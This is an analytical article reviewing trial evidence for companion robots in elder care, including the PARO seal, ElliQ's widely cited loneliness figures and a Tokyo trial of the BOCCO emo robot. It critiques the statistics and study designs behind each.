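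Adding pictures also increased the average response time, from 1.6 to 3.2 seconds with GPT-4o mini and from 1.3 to 1.7 seconds with models from the French company Mistral. Sievers used a different Mistral model for the text-only test, so the pictures may not account for all of that second difference. The tests used staged scenes and included no older users. A resident's room would add clutter and poor light, and the object she asks about may be behind the robot.

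Cameras could be far more valuable for detecting falls than for noticing what someone is wearing. Liu and colleagues built a Taiwanese care robot whose swivelling camera follows a person while a vision-language model checks the images for falls and abnormal postures. If it detects one, the robot stops, alerts staff and asks the person how they are. The team demonstrated this sequence but did not report what share of falls the robot detected or how many false alarms it raised, and they have not yet tested it in a real care home.

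If fall-detection software checked a picture every ten seconds, it would make 8,640 checks a day. Even an error rate of one in a thousand would mean about nine false alarms a day from a single robot, and staff might soon start ignoring them. The robot would also miss any fall behind a closed bathroom door, where most residents would not want a camera.

### Does the camera make the robot better company?

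No published trial seems to have compared the same talking robot with and without its camera and shown that the camera improved older people's conversations or wellbeing. The argument for vision is still reasonable, because people adapt to each other's expressions and surroundings, and *Towards Multimodal Social Conversations with Robots* (2025) argues that vision-language models can now give robots enough visual information to do the same.

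The nearest study, *Artificial Emotional Intelligence in Socially Assistive Robots for Older Adults*, tested a robot called Ryan with ten residents of an independent living facility in Colorado who had suspected or diagnosed early-stage dementia. Each resident had six sessions over three weeks. Half started with a version of Ryan that responded to emotions and half with one that did not, and they swapped after three sessions. Residents said slightly more to the responsive version, averaging 4.11 words per answer against 3.71, a statistically significant difference. The emotion measured from their faces and words did not differ significantly between versions. Their mood improved after sessions with either version.

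Even the extra 0.4 words may have little to do with the camera. The responsive version also analysed the person's words and showed facial expressions, while the other version kept a blank face. Several participants mentioned the smile as something they liked. A robot that smiled at suitable points in a script, without using a camera, might have done just as well.

*Is it possible for people to develop a sense of empathy*, a review, describes an experiment in which automatic expression recognition made a talking robot seem more empathic. People may judge a robot more empathic without feeling any better themselves.

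Some evidence suggests that a sufficiently perceptive observer would help. In *Let's make up a story*, a hidden operator watched older adults during a storytelling activity with a robot. When someone looked confused or overwhelmed, the operator repeated the prompt or moved on to the next question, which improved the flow of the conversation. However, the operator was human and could hear the participants as well as see them.

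## PARO, the robot seal, in dementia care

PARO doesn't hold conversations, so it avoids most of the problems that talking robots have with faint voices and long pauses. It is a furry robot shaped like a baby harp seal, 57 cm long and weighing 2.55 kg. The Japanese engineer Takanori Shibata began designing it in 1993 and based its cries on recordings of seals in Canada.

PARO's sensors detect touch, light, sound and posture, so it can register whether someone is stroking it, speaking near it or holding it. It responds by moving its head, flippers and tail, opening and closing its eyes, and making seal noises. According to *Increasing efficiency and well-being*, a review of assistive devices, a simple model of emotions lets PARO display happiness, anger or sleepiness, and it can learn to respond to a name.

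In 2009, US regulators classified PARO as a biofeedback device in Class 2, the middle of three risk classes for medical devices. The classification determines which rules the manufacturer has to follow, but does not show that PARO relieves the symptoms of dementia.

Someone with severe dementia may still enjoy stroking something soft, so researchers have been able to test PARO with people who were excluded from the Pepper trial in care homes. PARO doesn't speak, so it can't give anyone wrong advice about their medication, but people still talk to it. One relative quoted in *The benefits of and barriers to using a social robot PARO* called it "somebody to talk to". Some residents may believe it is alive, which is an ethical problem in itself.

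### The Queensland trial

In *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia*, Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017) tested PARO with 415 residents of 28 care facilities in Queensland, Australia. All had been diagnosed with dementia, and more than half lived in secure dementia units. They averaged between 6 and 9 on a 30-point cognitive test, which indicates severe impairment.

The researchers randomised whole facilities, so that residents in one group would not come across another group's seal. Nine facilities (138 residents) had a working PARO, ten (140 residents) had the same seal with its robotic features switched off, and nine (137 residents) continued with usual care.

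In both seal groups, a research assistant handed the seal to the resident with a short scripted introduction, left, and came back for it 15 minutes later. This happened three afternoons a week for ten weeks. In earlier studies, someone usually encouraged residents to interact with PARO, which made it hard to tell whether the seal or the person had helped. Residents had to agree to each session. Those given the working seal took part in an average of 25.8 of the 30 sessions, compared with 24.1 for those given the switched-off one.

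The assistants filmed residents before and during some of the sessions. Coders measured how much time each resident spent looking at the seal, talking to it, showing pleasure or being agitated. The analysis used each figure during the session minus the figure before it. Care staff also rated residents' agitation over the previous two weeks on a questionnaire scored from 14 to 70.

The paper's headline results for mood and agitation are hard to interpret, because they seem to average the week 10 results with results from before anyone had a seal. For agitation, the gap between the working seal and usual care was 0.60 at the start and 6.05 at week 10:

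(0.60 + 6.05) / 2 = 3.33

This is exactly the headline figure, and the other mood results also match. Including baseline scores in the average makes a real effect look about half its size, and can make a pre-existing difference look like an effect. For example, the switched-off seal's headline advantage over usual care in reducing neutral expressions is 3.58 points, but the gap was already 3.64 points before the sessions began.

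The table below therefore uses the separate week 10 results from the same paper. The video scores appear to be percentages of the time filmed.

| Difference at week 10 | Working seal vs switched-off seal | Working seal vs usual care | Switched-off seal vs usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | +12.3 (p < .0001) | n/a | n/a |
| Positive talk | +3.6 (p = .003) | n/a | n/a |
| Pleasure | +1.2 (p = .20) | +2.2 (p = .01) | +1.0 (p = .16) |
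| Neutral expression | −0.6 (p = .77) | −4.1 (p = .08) | −3.5 (p = .18) |
| Reduction in agitation, from video | +1.2 (p = .65) | +6.1 (p = .01) | +4.8 (p = .06) |
| Agitation score from staff (lower is better) | −1.2 (p = .64) | −3.9 (p = .08) | −2.7 (p = .31) |

If the scores are percentages, residents looked at the working seal for nearly two minutes longer per session than at the switched-off one. Compared with residents receiving usual care, they showed pleasure for about 20 seconds longer and were agitated for about a minute less. Anxiety, sadness and anger did not differ significantly between the groups at week 10.

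### What the electronics added

The switched-off seal had the same fur, weight and face as the working one, and it came with the same visits from a research assistant. Any advantage it had over usual care came from the visit and from having something soft to hold. Any advantage of the working seal over the switched-off one came from its movements, sounds and responses. The total effect is the sum of the two:

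working seal − usual care = (switched-off seal − usual care) + (working seal − switched-off seal)

For agitation on video, this gives 6.05 = 4.84 + 1.21, so about 80% of the apparent benefit occurred with the electronics off. For pleasure, it gives 2.19 = 0.99 + 1.20, so the share was about 45%. Both percentages are rough because the estimates behind them are imprecise.

The trial did not show that the working seal gave people more pleasure than the switched-off one. The working seal did significantly better than usual care and the switched-off seal did not, but the direct comparison of the two seals gives a p-value of .20. The trial also can't show that the seals were equally good, since a modest advantage for the working one is well within the margin of error.

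Even the evidence for advantages over usual care is weaker than it appears. The researchers compared the working seal with usual care on seven measures of mood and agitation, and a Bonferroni correction for seven tests would require a p-value below about .007. The results for pleasure (p = .013) and agitation (p = .010) don't meet this threshold, though the result for looking is well below it.

The clearest benefit of the working robot is that people looked at it more, as one would expect of an object that moves and chirps. This shows engagement but doesn't show that anyone felt better. That engagement may still be worthwhile for people with little else to attend to. Moyle and colleagues found that the residents spent most of their time sitting, lying down, sleeping or walking aimlessly.

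Some of the appeal was novelty. In the first week, pleasure scores were 5.5 points higher with the working seal than with the switched-off one, but the gap had fallen to 1.6 points by week 5 and 1.2 by week 10. Five weeks after the sessions ended, there was no sign of a lasting benefit.

Two measurement problems make the results less certain. Each video coder worked on only one of the three groups, so stricter coding could have made one group seem different from the others. The coders agreed closely in reliability tests, and subtracting the scores from the "before" footage should remove some of this bias. The staff questionnaire is a bigger problem because many staff left it incomplete or blank, and the paper gives changes in this score for only 209 of the 415 residents.

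*Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia*, a review, reports that step counts from armbands worn by some of the residents fell more with PARO, by day and at night. That could mean less restless pacing, but it could also mean less exercise.

### What the pooled trials show

Several recent meta-analyses combine the PARO trials with trials of other robots. *Intelligent Robot Interventions for People With Dementia* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) pooled 12 studies. *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (Kim and Jeon, 2026) found 34 randomised trials with 2,476 participants and pooled 20 of the trials, including some with children. *From Dogs to Robots* (Dai, Ting and colleagues, 2025) compared robot pets with live dogs as a treatment for depression. For loneliness, *Wired for companionship* (Mehrabi and Ghezelbash, 2025) pooled 19 studies of robots and voice assistants, and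 *Digital bridges to social connection* pooled four.

The effects below are in standard deviations, with positive numbers favouring the robot.

| Outcome | Review | Effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Agitation | Fan and colleagues | 0.36 (0.17 to 0.56) |
| Agitation | Kim and Jeon | 0.32 (−0.07 to 0.71) |
| Depression | Fan and colleagues | 0.20 (−0.15 to 0.54) |
| Depression | Kim and Jeon | 0.20 (−0.08 to 0.49) |
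| Depression, robot pets only | Dai and colleagues | 1.21 (−0.38 to 2.79) |
| Quality of life | Fan and colleagues | 0.05 (−0.30 to 0.41) |
| Quality of life | Kim and Jeon | 0.15 (−0.41 to 0.71) |
| Loneliness | Mehrabi and Ghezelbash | 0.59 (0.26 to 0.92) |
| Loneliness, robot pets only | *Digital bridges to social connection* | 1.17 (0.11 to 2.24) |
| Loneliness, conversational robots only | *Digital bridges to social connection* | 0.08 (−0.48 to 0.64) |

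The two agitation estimates are nearly the same size, and would amount to between three and four points on the staff questionnaire used in Queensland. Fan and colleagues report a significant result and Kim and Jeon do not, mainly because they calculated the uncertainty differently. Fan and colleagues used a method that assumes every trial estimates the same true effect. Kim and Jeon allowed the effect to vary between settings and widened the interval because four trials provide little information about that variation. Their approach is safer with so few trials.

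Kim and Jeon's agitation estimate comes entirely from four PARO trials. One of them, by Petersen and colleagues, contributed scores from an anxiety scale rather than an agitation scale, and its published table doesn't make clear whether symptoms went up or down. Kim and Jeon assumed they went down. Without that trial, the estimate falls to 0.23.

Kim and Jeon rated the certainty of the evidence on agitation, depression and quality of life as very low, the lowest of four levels. They judged none of the 34 trials to be at low risk of bias, partly because people know whether they have a robot. Their only statistically significant result was an improvement of 0.44 in neuropsychiatric symptoms, a broad category that includes delusions, anxiety and apathy. They rated the certainty of this result as low. It was based on six trials, and leaving out any one of five of them made it non-significant.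 Fan and colleagues found almost no effect on these symptoms.

The depression figures in *From Dogs to Robots* look implausibly large. Dai and colleagues report that live dogs improved depression by 2.04 standard deviations, and dog therapy combined with walking practice by 4.82. Effects this large are very rare in any treatment for depression, and only five of the paper's 20 trials were at low risk of bias.

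The loneliness estimate is the most favourable to robots, but it is probably too high. Eleven of the 19 studies had no control group, and the pattern of results suggests that small studies with disappointing findings went unpublished. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash found a larger effect in the controlled studies, 0.88, but results varied widely between those studies. They also list a control group of 11 for the Pepper trial, which matches the number of residents who had the generic Pepper rather than the ten who had no robot. If they used the generic Pepper group as the control, they counted the difference between two robot groups as the effect of having a robot.

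It isn't clear whether robot pets work better than robots that talk. *Digital bridges to social connection* reports a large difference between them, but this is based on two trials of each kind, and one of the trials of talking robots involved younger people with mental health problems. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash found no significant difference between types of robot. Fan and colleagues conclude that a robot's appearance has no effect, but so few trials can't establish that.

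A Spanish trial compared PARO with the humanoid robot Nao in therapy sessions for nursing-home residents with dementia. According to *Psychosocial Health Interventions by Social Robots*, apathy improved more with either robot than in the control group, but delusions worsened with Nao and irritability rose with PARO. The same review lists quality of life as higher with PARO in the trial's second phase, while Kim and Jeon report a quality-of-life result that favoured the control group. The reason for this discrepancy may be that lower scores on the questionnaire mean better quality of life.

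### Cost and cleaning

PARO has typically sold for several thousand dollars. Joy for All cats and dogs, which are simpler battery-powered pets, cost a small fraction of that, and a soft toy costs even less. *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2026) cites an economic analysis that found PARO cost-effective for agitation compared with group activities and sensory therapies. But a care home could also buy a soft toy, and PARO's electronics had no clear effect on agitation in Queensland.

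Moyle and colleagues sensibly suggest that a soft toy may be good enough when money is short, but the "plush toy" in their trial was a PARO with its electronics disabled. They didn't test a light toy from a shop, which may feel quite different on someone's lap.

Some evidence supports the cheaper robots. The largest effect on neuropsychiatric symptoms in Kim and Jeon's review, 1.05 standard deviations, came from a four-month British trial of Joy for All pets, which analysed 63 residents. This result doesn't establish that they work better than PARO, because small trials often produce exaggerated effects and the residents and settings differed. None of these reviews describes a trial that randomly assigned residents to PARO or a cheaper robot pet.

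Sharing a PARO reduces the cost per resident but makes hygiene harder. In the Japanese trial by Inoue and colleagues, each seal served four or five residents, who handled it together in a common room. PARO can't be machine-washed, so someone has to clean its fur by hand between users, and the cost should include this labour. Inoue and colleagues say that PARO is designed for facilities with strict hygiene, but they don't report any infection results. They stopped recruiting in March 2020 because of COVID-19.

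### Residents who dislike the seal

Residents in Queensland showed more anger with the working PARO than under usual care in weeks 1 and 5, by about one point each time. In week 5 they also showed more anger than residents with the switched-off seal. In the videos, a small group appeared to account for most of this anger. Some disliked having an activity interrupted, some were upset when other residents kept handling the seal, and some objected when the assistant took it away. They did not appear to be angry at the seal itself, but Moyle and colleagues acknowledge that anger may be an adverse effect of PARO.

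Inoue and colleagues reported no harm, but they had asked staff beforehand which residents disliked animals or soft toys, and they excluded anyone who reacted badly when first shown the seal. These precautions were right for those residents, but they mean the trial can't show how often PARO frightens people or how staff should respond when it does.

It is hard to predict who will benefit from PARO. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* describes an analysis in which residents with milder cognitive impairment and less agitation gained more from the robot. The researchers recommended it only for people with low to moderate agitation. But Kim and Jeon report that in a Norwegian trial, quality of life improved only in residents with severe dementia. A care home would do better to watch how a resident reacts to PARO than to decide from a test score.

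### A fair comparison for a talking robot

Inoue and colleagues compared one hour-long PARO session a week with three, and had no group without PARO. The staff's ratings of their own burden improved more with three sessions, but the groups started at different levels and the staff presumably knew how often the sessions were held. A comparison group with a switched-off PARO would have helped to separate the robot's effect from that of a new activity in the common room.

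Trials of talking robots such as Pepper need a similar control. A tablet running the same conversation software with the same voice, for the same number of minutes, would be better than a switched-off robot, which residents would probably think was broken. If residents do just as well with the tablet, the care home doesn't need to pay for a robot. Testing a smart speaker with the same software would show whether a face or a screen adds anything. Lima and colleagues made a similar comparison of engagement with a speaker, a tablet and a robot.

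Comparing PARO with a human visitor in a trial would show how much residents lose if a robot replaces company. *Interventions against loneliness and social isolation in older adults* (Bergsträsser, Schmahl and colleagues, 2026) found that group meetings and other programmes without technology tended to reduce loneliness more than technological ones. The review excluded care homes, and all 24 of its randomised trials were at high risk of bias. A robot that does worse than a visitor may still be useful on days when nobody comes, so the trial should also include a group that receives neither.

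These comparisons need far more people than most robot trials have had, because the difference between two conditions that both offer company will be smaller than the difference between a robot and no intervention. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between a robot and a tablet, researchers would need about 390 people in each group, and more if they randomised whole care homes. The Queensland trial had about 140 people per group, and the Pepper trial had at most 12.

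## Robots for people living alone: ElliQ's loneliness figures and a Japanese trial

In the Queensland trial, a research assistant brought PARO to each resident and took it away 15 minutes later. Someone who lives alone has to manage a robot for months without that help, and the usual argument for giving them one is that they are lonely. The 95% figure often cited in support, for a talking tabletop robot called ElliQ, is almost certainly the share of surveyed users who said they felt less lonely. It is widely repeated as a 95% reduction in loneliness among older New Yorkers, which nobody seems to have measured. A randomised trial of another robot, BOCCO emo, in Tokyo measured loneliness before and after and found an improvement much smaller than 95%, though human operators wrote the robot's replies.

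### A robot that speaks first

ElliQ, made by the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, has a small screen and a separate device about the size of a table lamp. The device has no face, but it swivels and lights up when it talks, according to The Star's *For older people who are lonely, is the solution a robot friend?* (2024). ElliQ can chat, play games, make video calls and remind people to take their medication. *Would you leave grandma with a companion robot?* (Banse, 2023) describes it taking an 83-year-old woman for a virtual coffee in Venice, with café music playing and gondolas on the screen.

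Unlike an ordinary smart speaker, ElliQ starts conversations. *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024) describes how the robot uses a camera and a microphone to sense what is happening in the room. An algorithm then chooses a suggestion based on the person's habits, their response to earlier suggestions, the mood of what they say and what else has happened that day. If someone always turns down morning exercises but enjoys a quiz after lunch, the robot should start to offer more quizzes. The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check how well this works.

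During tests with about 200 people in California and Florida in 2018 and 2019, the company adjusted how often ElliQ speaks up, but it did not publish the results academically. It began selling the robot in 2022 and added generative AI to a new version in January 2024. The New York figure predates that version.

Some users value the robot. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes a widower in Beacon, New York, who still talks to his ElliQ every day after about four years. A widow told Fortune (2023) that she wasn't sure she would have got through the months after her husband's death without it. When she fell, ElliQ heard her and called a neighbour, then her daughter. Banse (2023) reported that neither ElliQ nor Alexa could dial 911 directly. A person who lives alone therefore needs a contact who will pick up the phone.

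### Who pays for it

ElliQ costs $250 to start and $60 a month, according to AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health*, but many users get it free from a public agency. In May 2022 New York's Office for the Aging announced it would give away more than 800. WAMC's *New York matches AI robots to isolated seniors* (2023) puts the program's cost at $1.4 million over two years, or about $1,700 per robot. By September 2023 the office had placed just over 300 of a planned 834. Local staff screen applicants for loneliness and exclude people with dementia.

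Washington State started smaller, in April 2023, when a regional agency gave ElliQ to 20 older people in rural areas near the Pacific coast, paying partly with leftover COVID relief money. In March 2026 the state's Medicaid programme, which provides health coverage for people on low incomes, began to cover the robot for eligible people who receive care at home, with no cap on numbers. The company's chief executive, Dor Skuler, said in Fierce Healthcare's *Intuition Robotics secures Medicaid coverage for social AI robot ElliQ* that no Medicaid programme had fully reimbursed a social AI robot before.

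The financial case for the robot is that it costs far less than a nursing home. Skuler argues that even one more year of independence would make it worthwhile. That holds if the robot provides the extra year, but the evidence that it does is anecdotal. Jan Worrell, who took part in the pilot, cancelled her deposit on an assisted living place about two months in. *To Stay in Her Home, She Let In an A.I. Robot* (Saslow, 2026) reports that she was still living alone at 85. But she had also got a medical alert wristwatch, which may well have mattered more to her safety.

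Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ, the AI Smart Care Device, to Help Washington Medicaid Recipients* (2026) cites the pilot as proof of the robot's impact. It reports that 95% of participants were less lonely, but that 43% felt "safer, less lonely, and less anxious". Both figures could be true if the 43% counts only people who reported all three benefits, or who brought them up unprompted. The press release doesn't explain the difference or give the number of people who answered. They can't be exactly the original 20 participants, because 43% of 20 is 8.6 people.

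The pilot agency had planned to assess participants' health at the start and again after a year. Those results would be more useful than the percentages, but the release doesn't include them. The Medicaid programmes also cover younger adults with physical, intellectual or developmental disabilities, and applicants must show that they need a certain level of care, so a survey of fairly independent older people is a poor guide to how well ElliQ will suit people in these programmes.

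### Where the 95% came from

The "95% Reduction in Loneliness" comes from the headline of a press release issued on 1 August 2023 by New York's Office for the Aging (NYSOFA, 2023) and Intuition Robotics. Broadbent and colleagues repeat the phrase and report a sample of 107 older adults who had had ElliQ for at least 30 days. There was no control group.

Other sources give the 95% figure as a share of users. In Fortune's account, the head of the agency said that 95% of users had reported a reduction in loneliness. Sealy Center on Aging's *The Future of Aging at Home Starts Here* (2026) also gives the figure as 95% of participants and attributes it to the company. However, *‘She Makes Me Laugh’* (Small, 2026) still makes the stronger claim, describing the robot as "reducing loneliness by 95%".

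None of these accounts gives the question that the 107 people answered. In *The Impact Of The State-Funded Program On Older New Yorkers* (2024), Intuition Robotics cites the 95% reduction and asks, "What does that mean exactly?" It answers that people used the robot more than 30 times a day, six days a week, and that 75% of these interactions concerned their wellbeing. This describes engagement but doesn't explain the loneliness figure.

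The most likely source of New York's loneliness figure is the CoBot-I-7, a short questionnaire that Broadbent and colleagues used in an earlier survey of ElliQ users. One item asks whether people feel less lonely when the robot is with them. If New York used that item, its result covers only how people feel in the robot's company. A man could feel less lonely while chatting to ElliQ over breakfast and still be as lonely as ever at night.

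Measuring a percentage reduction in loneliness requires a score from before the robot arrived and another from after. New York's screening already asked applicants questions such as how often they felt that no one really knew them well, so the office could have scored those answers and asked the same questions again a few months later. If it did, the 95% figure doesn't appear to be based on the results.

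### Ninety-five per cent of people, or of loneliness?

Suppose 20 people get a robot, and each starts with a score of 20 on the ULS-8, the loneliness scale that runs from 8 to 32. After a month, 19 of them score 19 and one still scores 20. Then 95% of the users are less lonely, and a survey could truthfully report this. The average score has fallen from 20 to 19.05. Because the scale starts at 8, the group has gone from 12 points above the minimum to 11.05:

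(12 − 11.05) / 12 ≈ 8%

Loneliness could fall by 95% only if the average score dropped to 8.6, which would require almost everyone to give the least lonely answer to almost every question. In the Pepper trial, the largest average improvement on this scale was 1.6 points.

The survey figure shows how many people reported a benefit, but not how much they benefited. It would be the same if all 19 people had dropped ten points, so the improvement could also have been large.

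### The robot asks how it is doing

Broadbent and colleagues give more detail about their earlier survey, which covered users from 15 programmes run by healthcare and public organisations, including some of the New Yorkers. Of the 278 people approached, 173 answered (62%). They had been registered with ElliQ for more than nine months on average. Eighty per cent agreed or strongly agreed that they were less lonely with the robot, and 56% that it helped them connect with other people. Their quality of life was better or very much better according to 74%, or 90% including those who answered "somewhat better". Counting weaker answers in a similar way might explain why the loneliness figure was 95% in New York and 80% in this survey.

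The 62% response rate is decent for a customer survey, but respondents had used the robot on more days than non-respondents. About 138 respondents agreed that they felt less lonely. If none of the 105 non-respondents would have agreed, the share among everyone approached would be 50%. If they would have agreed half as often as respondents, it would be 65%. The survey also included only people who had used ElliQ for at least 30 days, which excluded anyone who returned it after two weeks.

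ElliQ itself presented the survey questions, and the team chose to wait at least 30 days to allow "possible companionship to evolve." This is a reasonable way to reach people at home, but it is likely to get polite answers. Some users love the robot, and one told WAMC that she wondered whether it had feelings. Someone who wonders that might not want to tell ElliQ that it is no help. People who got the robot free may also worry, rightly or not, that a bad review would mean losing it.

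Broadbent and colleagues say they used the CoBot-I-7 questionnaire because the alternatives were too complex. But it was new, and the University of Auckland's *Could AI-powered 'companion' robots combat loneliness?* (2023) reports that researchers on the ElliQ paper were developing it themselves. Established loneliness scales cover how often people feel alone or left out and don't mention a robot, so respondents don't have to judge what caused the change. In the Tokyo trial, people with an average age of 82 filled in a 20-question scale of this kind on their own.

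Intuition Robotics' *2022 ElliQ Impact Report* says it used the standard UCLA loneliness scale with 40 users who opted in. However, the only results it gives are for agreement with statements about ElliQ, which are not part of that scale. Most respondents agreed that the robot made them less lonely, and none disagreed.

| Survey | People who answered | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Company survey, 2022 | 40 | Most agreed that ElliQ reduced loneliness |
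| Fifteen programmes | 173 of 278 | 80% felt less lonely with the robot there |
| New York, 2023 | 107 | "95% reduction in loneliness" |
| Washington pilot, 2026 | Not given | 95% reported less loneliness |

A page for Washington case managers on the ElliQ website gives another figure, 93%, again without the number of people surveyed. These consistent results are less reassuring than they seem because the surveys share many weaknesses and some respondents.

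Skuler is one of the paper's authors. Broadbent, a health psychologist at the University of Auckland, told Demaitre that the company had primarily run the study (*CoBot-I-7 scale study finds that Intuition Robotics' ElliQ provides companionship*, 2024). Demaitre writes that the study had randomised controls, but it did not. A heading in the article says that ElliQ is better than a tablet, but Broadbent was describing other research, in which people assigned to "a robot" followed exercise and relaxation instructions more often than people assigned to a tablet.

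Broadbent and colleagues are more cautious than most of the coverage of their paper. They acknowledge possible response bias and call for randomised trials that use validated scales to compare social robots with other treatments for loneliness. Broadbent told Demaitre that the next step would be a trial, "half with ElliQ and half with something else".

It is unclear whether anyone has completed such a trial. If one had gone well, Intuition Robotics would probably have mentioned it when it announced the Medicaid coverage, but the company cited only the pilot. In October 2026 the University of Texas Medical Branch was recruiting people aged 65 and over to use ElliQ at home for about eight weeks. The recruitment announcement doesn't mention a control group. The study's leader, Melissa Morrow, wants to learn how people use the robot and says it would also be a finding if ElliQ didn't fit into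 someone's life. The existing surveys are poor evidence on that question because they left out people who gave up early.

### BOCCO emo in Tokyo

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) tested BOCCO emo, a small Japanese communication robot, with people aged 65 and over who lived alone in and around Tokyo. All had scored as lonely on a three-question screening test. A computer randomly assigned 36 people to have the robot for four weeks and 37 to go without, though the control group could borrow one afterwards. Five people dropped out, leaving 34 in each group. Their average age was 82, and 64 of the 68 were women.

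The researchers chose the full UCLA Loneliness Scale in advance as the main outcome. It has 20 questions, and scores range from 20 to 80. Participants filled it in themselves before and after the four weeks. The last column below is the change with the robot minus the change without it.

| Outcome (range) | With robot | Without robot | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (20–80) | −3.7 | −0.6 | −3.1 (−5.9 to −0.4) |
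| Psychological wellbeing (0–25) | +2.1 | +0.1 | +1.9 (0.1 to 3.7) |
| Depression (0–24) | −2.0 | −0.7 | −1.3 (−3.3 to 0.7) |
| Frequency of laughter (1–8) | +0.5 | 0.0 | +0.5 (−0.2 to 1.1) |
| Contacts with other people per month | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 (−7.6 to 7.8) |

Loneliness fell significantly more with the robot (p = .03). By the same calculation as in the ULS-8 example, it fell by about 17% in the robot group and 3% in the control group. The difference of 3.1 points equals a one-step change in about three of the 20 answers. That is about 0.28 standard deviations, or half the pooled effect that Mehrabi and Ghezelbash found.

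The difference is also less than half the 7 points that the researchers had planned the trial around. An earlier PARO trial had found a 7-point difference, and they considered it meaningful. The confidence interval extends only to 5.9, so the trial is evidence against an effect as large as 7 points, though a smaller effect may still matter to a lonely person. To explain the result, Murayama and Takase suggest that Japanese people tend to suppress negative emotions, or that robots help less at home than in a care facility. A simpler explanation is that the earlier PARO trial overestimated the effect.

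The result for wellbeing is weaker because it was one of seven secondary outcomes, and its p-value of .04 would not remain significant after correction for seven tests. Self-rated health, confidence in managing one's own health and trust in other people hardly differed between the groups. The conference abstract *Effect of social robots in reducing loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) reports that laughter "tended to increase", but the full paper gives a p-value of .18.

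Participants knew whether they had a robot, which could have biased the results. The recruitment flyers should have limited this bias a little, because they mentioned daily conversation with a robot and did not stress loneliness. But people in the control group had volunteered for a robot and were told to wait for it, so some bias may remain.

### People behind the robot

The more important limitation for anyone buying an autonomous robot is that human operators wrote BOCCO emo's conversational replies. When a participant told the robot about her day, the system sent her voice message to a trained operator, who wrote a sympathetic reply for the robot to read aloud. Operators worked in shifts around the clock. Relatives could also type messages on a smartphone for the robot to speak. Only the routine parts, such as reminders, quizzes and morning and evening greetings, were programmed in advance.

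Participants exchanged an average of 5.5 messages a day with the robot. One 90-year-old woman said that talking to BOCCO was similar to talking to a person. A person was in fact writing the replies, and apparently nobody pretended that the robot was acting alone, as they would in a Wizard of Oz experiment. Murayama and Takase report that participants found the conversation more authentic because people, not AI, wrote the words.

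The trial tested a staffed messaging service delivered through a robot. Since the control group got no service at all, the benefit could have come from the operators, the relatives, the reminders, the robot's presence or the novelty. A daily phone call from a stranger might have helped as much. Murayama and Takase nevertheless think their findings probably apply to other social robots, because users of fully automated ones describe similar experiences. But people can describe two services similarly but benefit from one much more than the other. A three-group trial could test this directly by giving one group a robot with replies written by operators, another a robot with replies written by an LLM, and the third no robot.

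The Tokyo figures also show why a survey without a control group can mislead. Murayama and Takase don't report how many individuals improved, but we can estimate it from the average and spread of the changes. If the changes roughly followed a bell curve, loneliness scores fell for about 70% of the people with the robot and about 50% of the people without one. Loneliness scores move up and down anyway, and people selected when they are especially lonely tend to improve. If the Tokyo team had surveyed only the robot group, it could have reported that 70% of users became less lonely, though most of them might have improved without a robot.

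Unlike the trial, the ElliQ surveys cover a robot that runs without operators, over many months, in ordinary homes. They are fairly good evidence that a large group of people keep using ElliQ and believe it helps them. The trial is better evidence of cause and effect, but it tested a different service and lasted only four weeks. Together, they make it plausible that ElliQ helps some people a little, but they don't establish that it reduces loneliness.

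### Uninvited conversation

The best argument for having ElliQ speak first is that a person who is lonely or depressed may not feel like starting a conversation, so a robot that waits for the user to speak could go unused. But Broadbent and colleagues report that some users were surprised or annoyed when it prompted them several times a day. They concluded that it best suits people who live alone and don't consider themselves socially active.

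ElliQ's loneliness figures don't show how many people were annoyed, or how many of them returned the robot. Researchers at the University of Melbourne interviewed 16 older people about ElliQ and similar robots and found that some were keen while others were negative. A reminder to drink water may feel kind to a widow who hasn't spoken to anyone for days, but patronising to someone who is used to looking after themselves.

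This may become more of an issue as the robot takes on more health tasks. Oitzman and Demaitre (2026), in *Negotiating independence*, report that ElliQ can now track goals and care plans, which gives it more to remind people about. Users can choose their own health goals, and Skuler says the robot asks permission before it contacts anyone. It would also help if users could easily set how often it speaks, and if the company published how often they turn down its suggestions.

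Because ElliQ speaks first, its usage figures are also harder to interpret. Accounts of the robot give averages of 30, 37, 45 and 60 interactions a day, without defining an interaction. If ElliQ asks whether someone slept well and the person says "fine", that exchange may count as one. A high number could mean that the person enjoys the robot's company or only that the robot talks often.

Enjoying a robot's company can lead people to spend less time with others. WAMC describes Martha Lipham, a wheelchair user in a senior living facility in Elmira, New York, who likes ElliQ more than the people she plays bingo with. One Thursday she skipped bingo to talk to the robot. Lipham would probably be counted as a success in a survey because she feels less lonely, but she is also seeing less of her neighbours. Allison Marziliano, who studies loneliness at Northwell Health on Long Island, warns that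 a robot could harm the social lives of extremely lonely people, because they are already less inclined to talk to others.

We can't tell from Lipham's case how common this is. Rosemary Uzzo, another user in the same report, found a Facebook group of ElliQ owners and was hoping to organise gatherings. In the Tokyo trial, contact with friends and relatives stayed almost exactly the same, at about 37 occasions a month in both groups. This is mildly reassuring, but the margin of error was nearly eight contacts a month either way, and four weeks is a short time for someone to withdraw from a social group.

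### Who can't use it

ElliQ speaks only English and is available only in the United States, according to its website. A lonely New Yorker who speaks only Spanish or Cantonese therefore can't use it, even if the state is paying. It also needs WiFi, which people who get the robot for free may still have to pay for, and some of the most isolated people live where connections are poor.

Broadbent and colleagues add that users need to be able to speak, hear and touch a screen. Age-related hearing loss is common among ElliQ's intended users, and even with captions, someone who can't hear well may not notice when it starts talking from across the room. Users also ran into technical faults, and the researchers recommend telephone support and home visits from technicians. People with no relatives nearby would depend on that support most.

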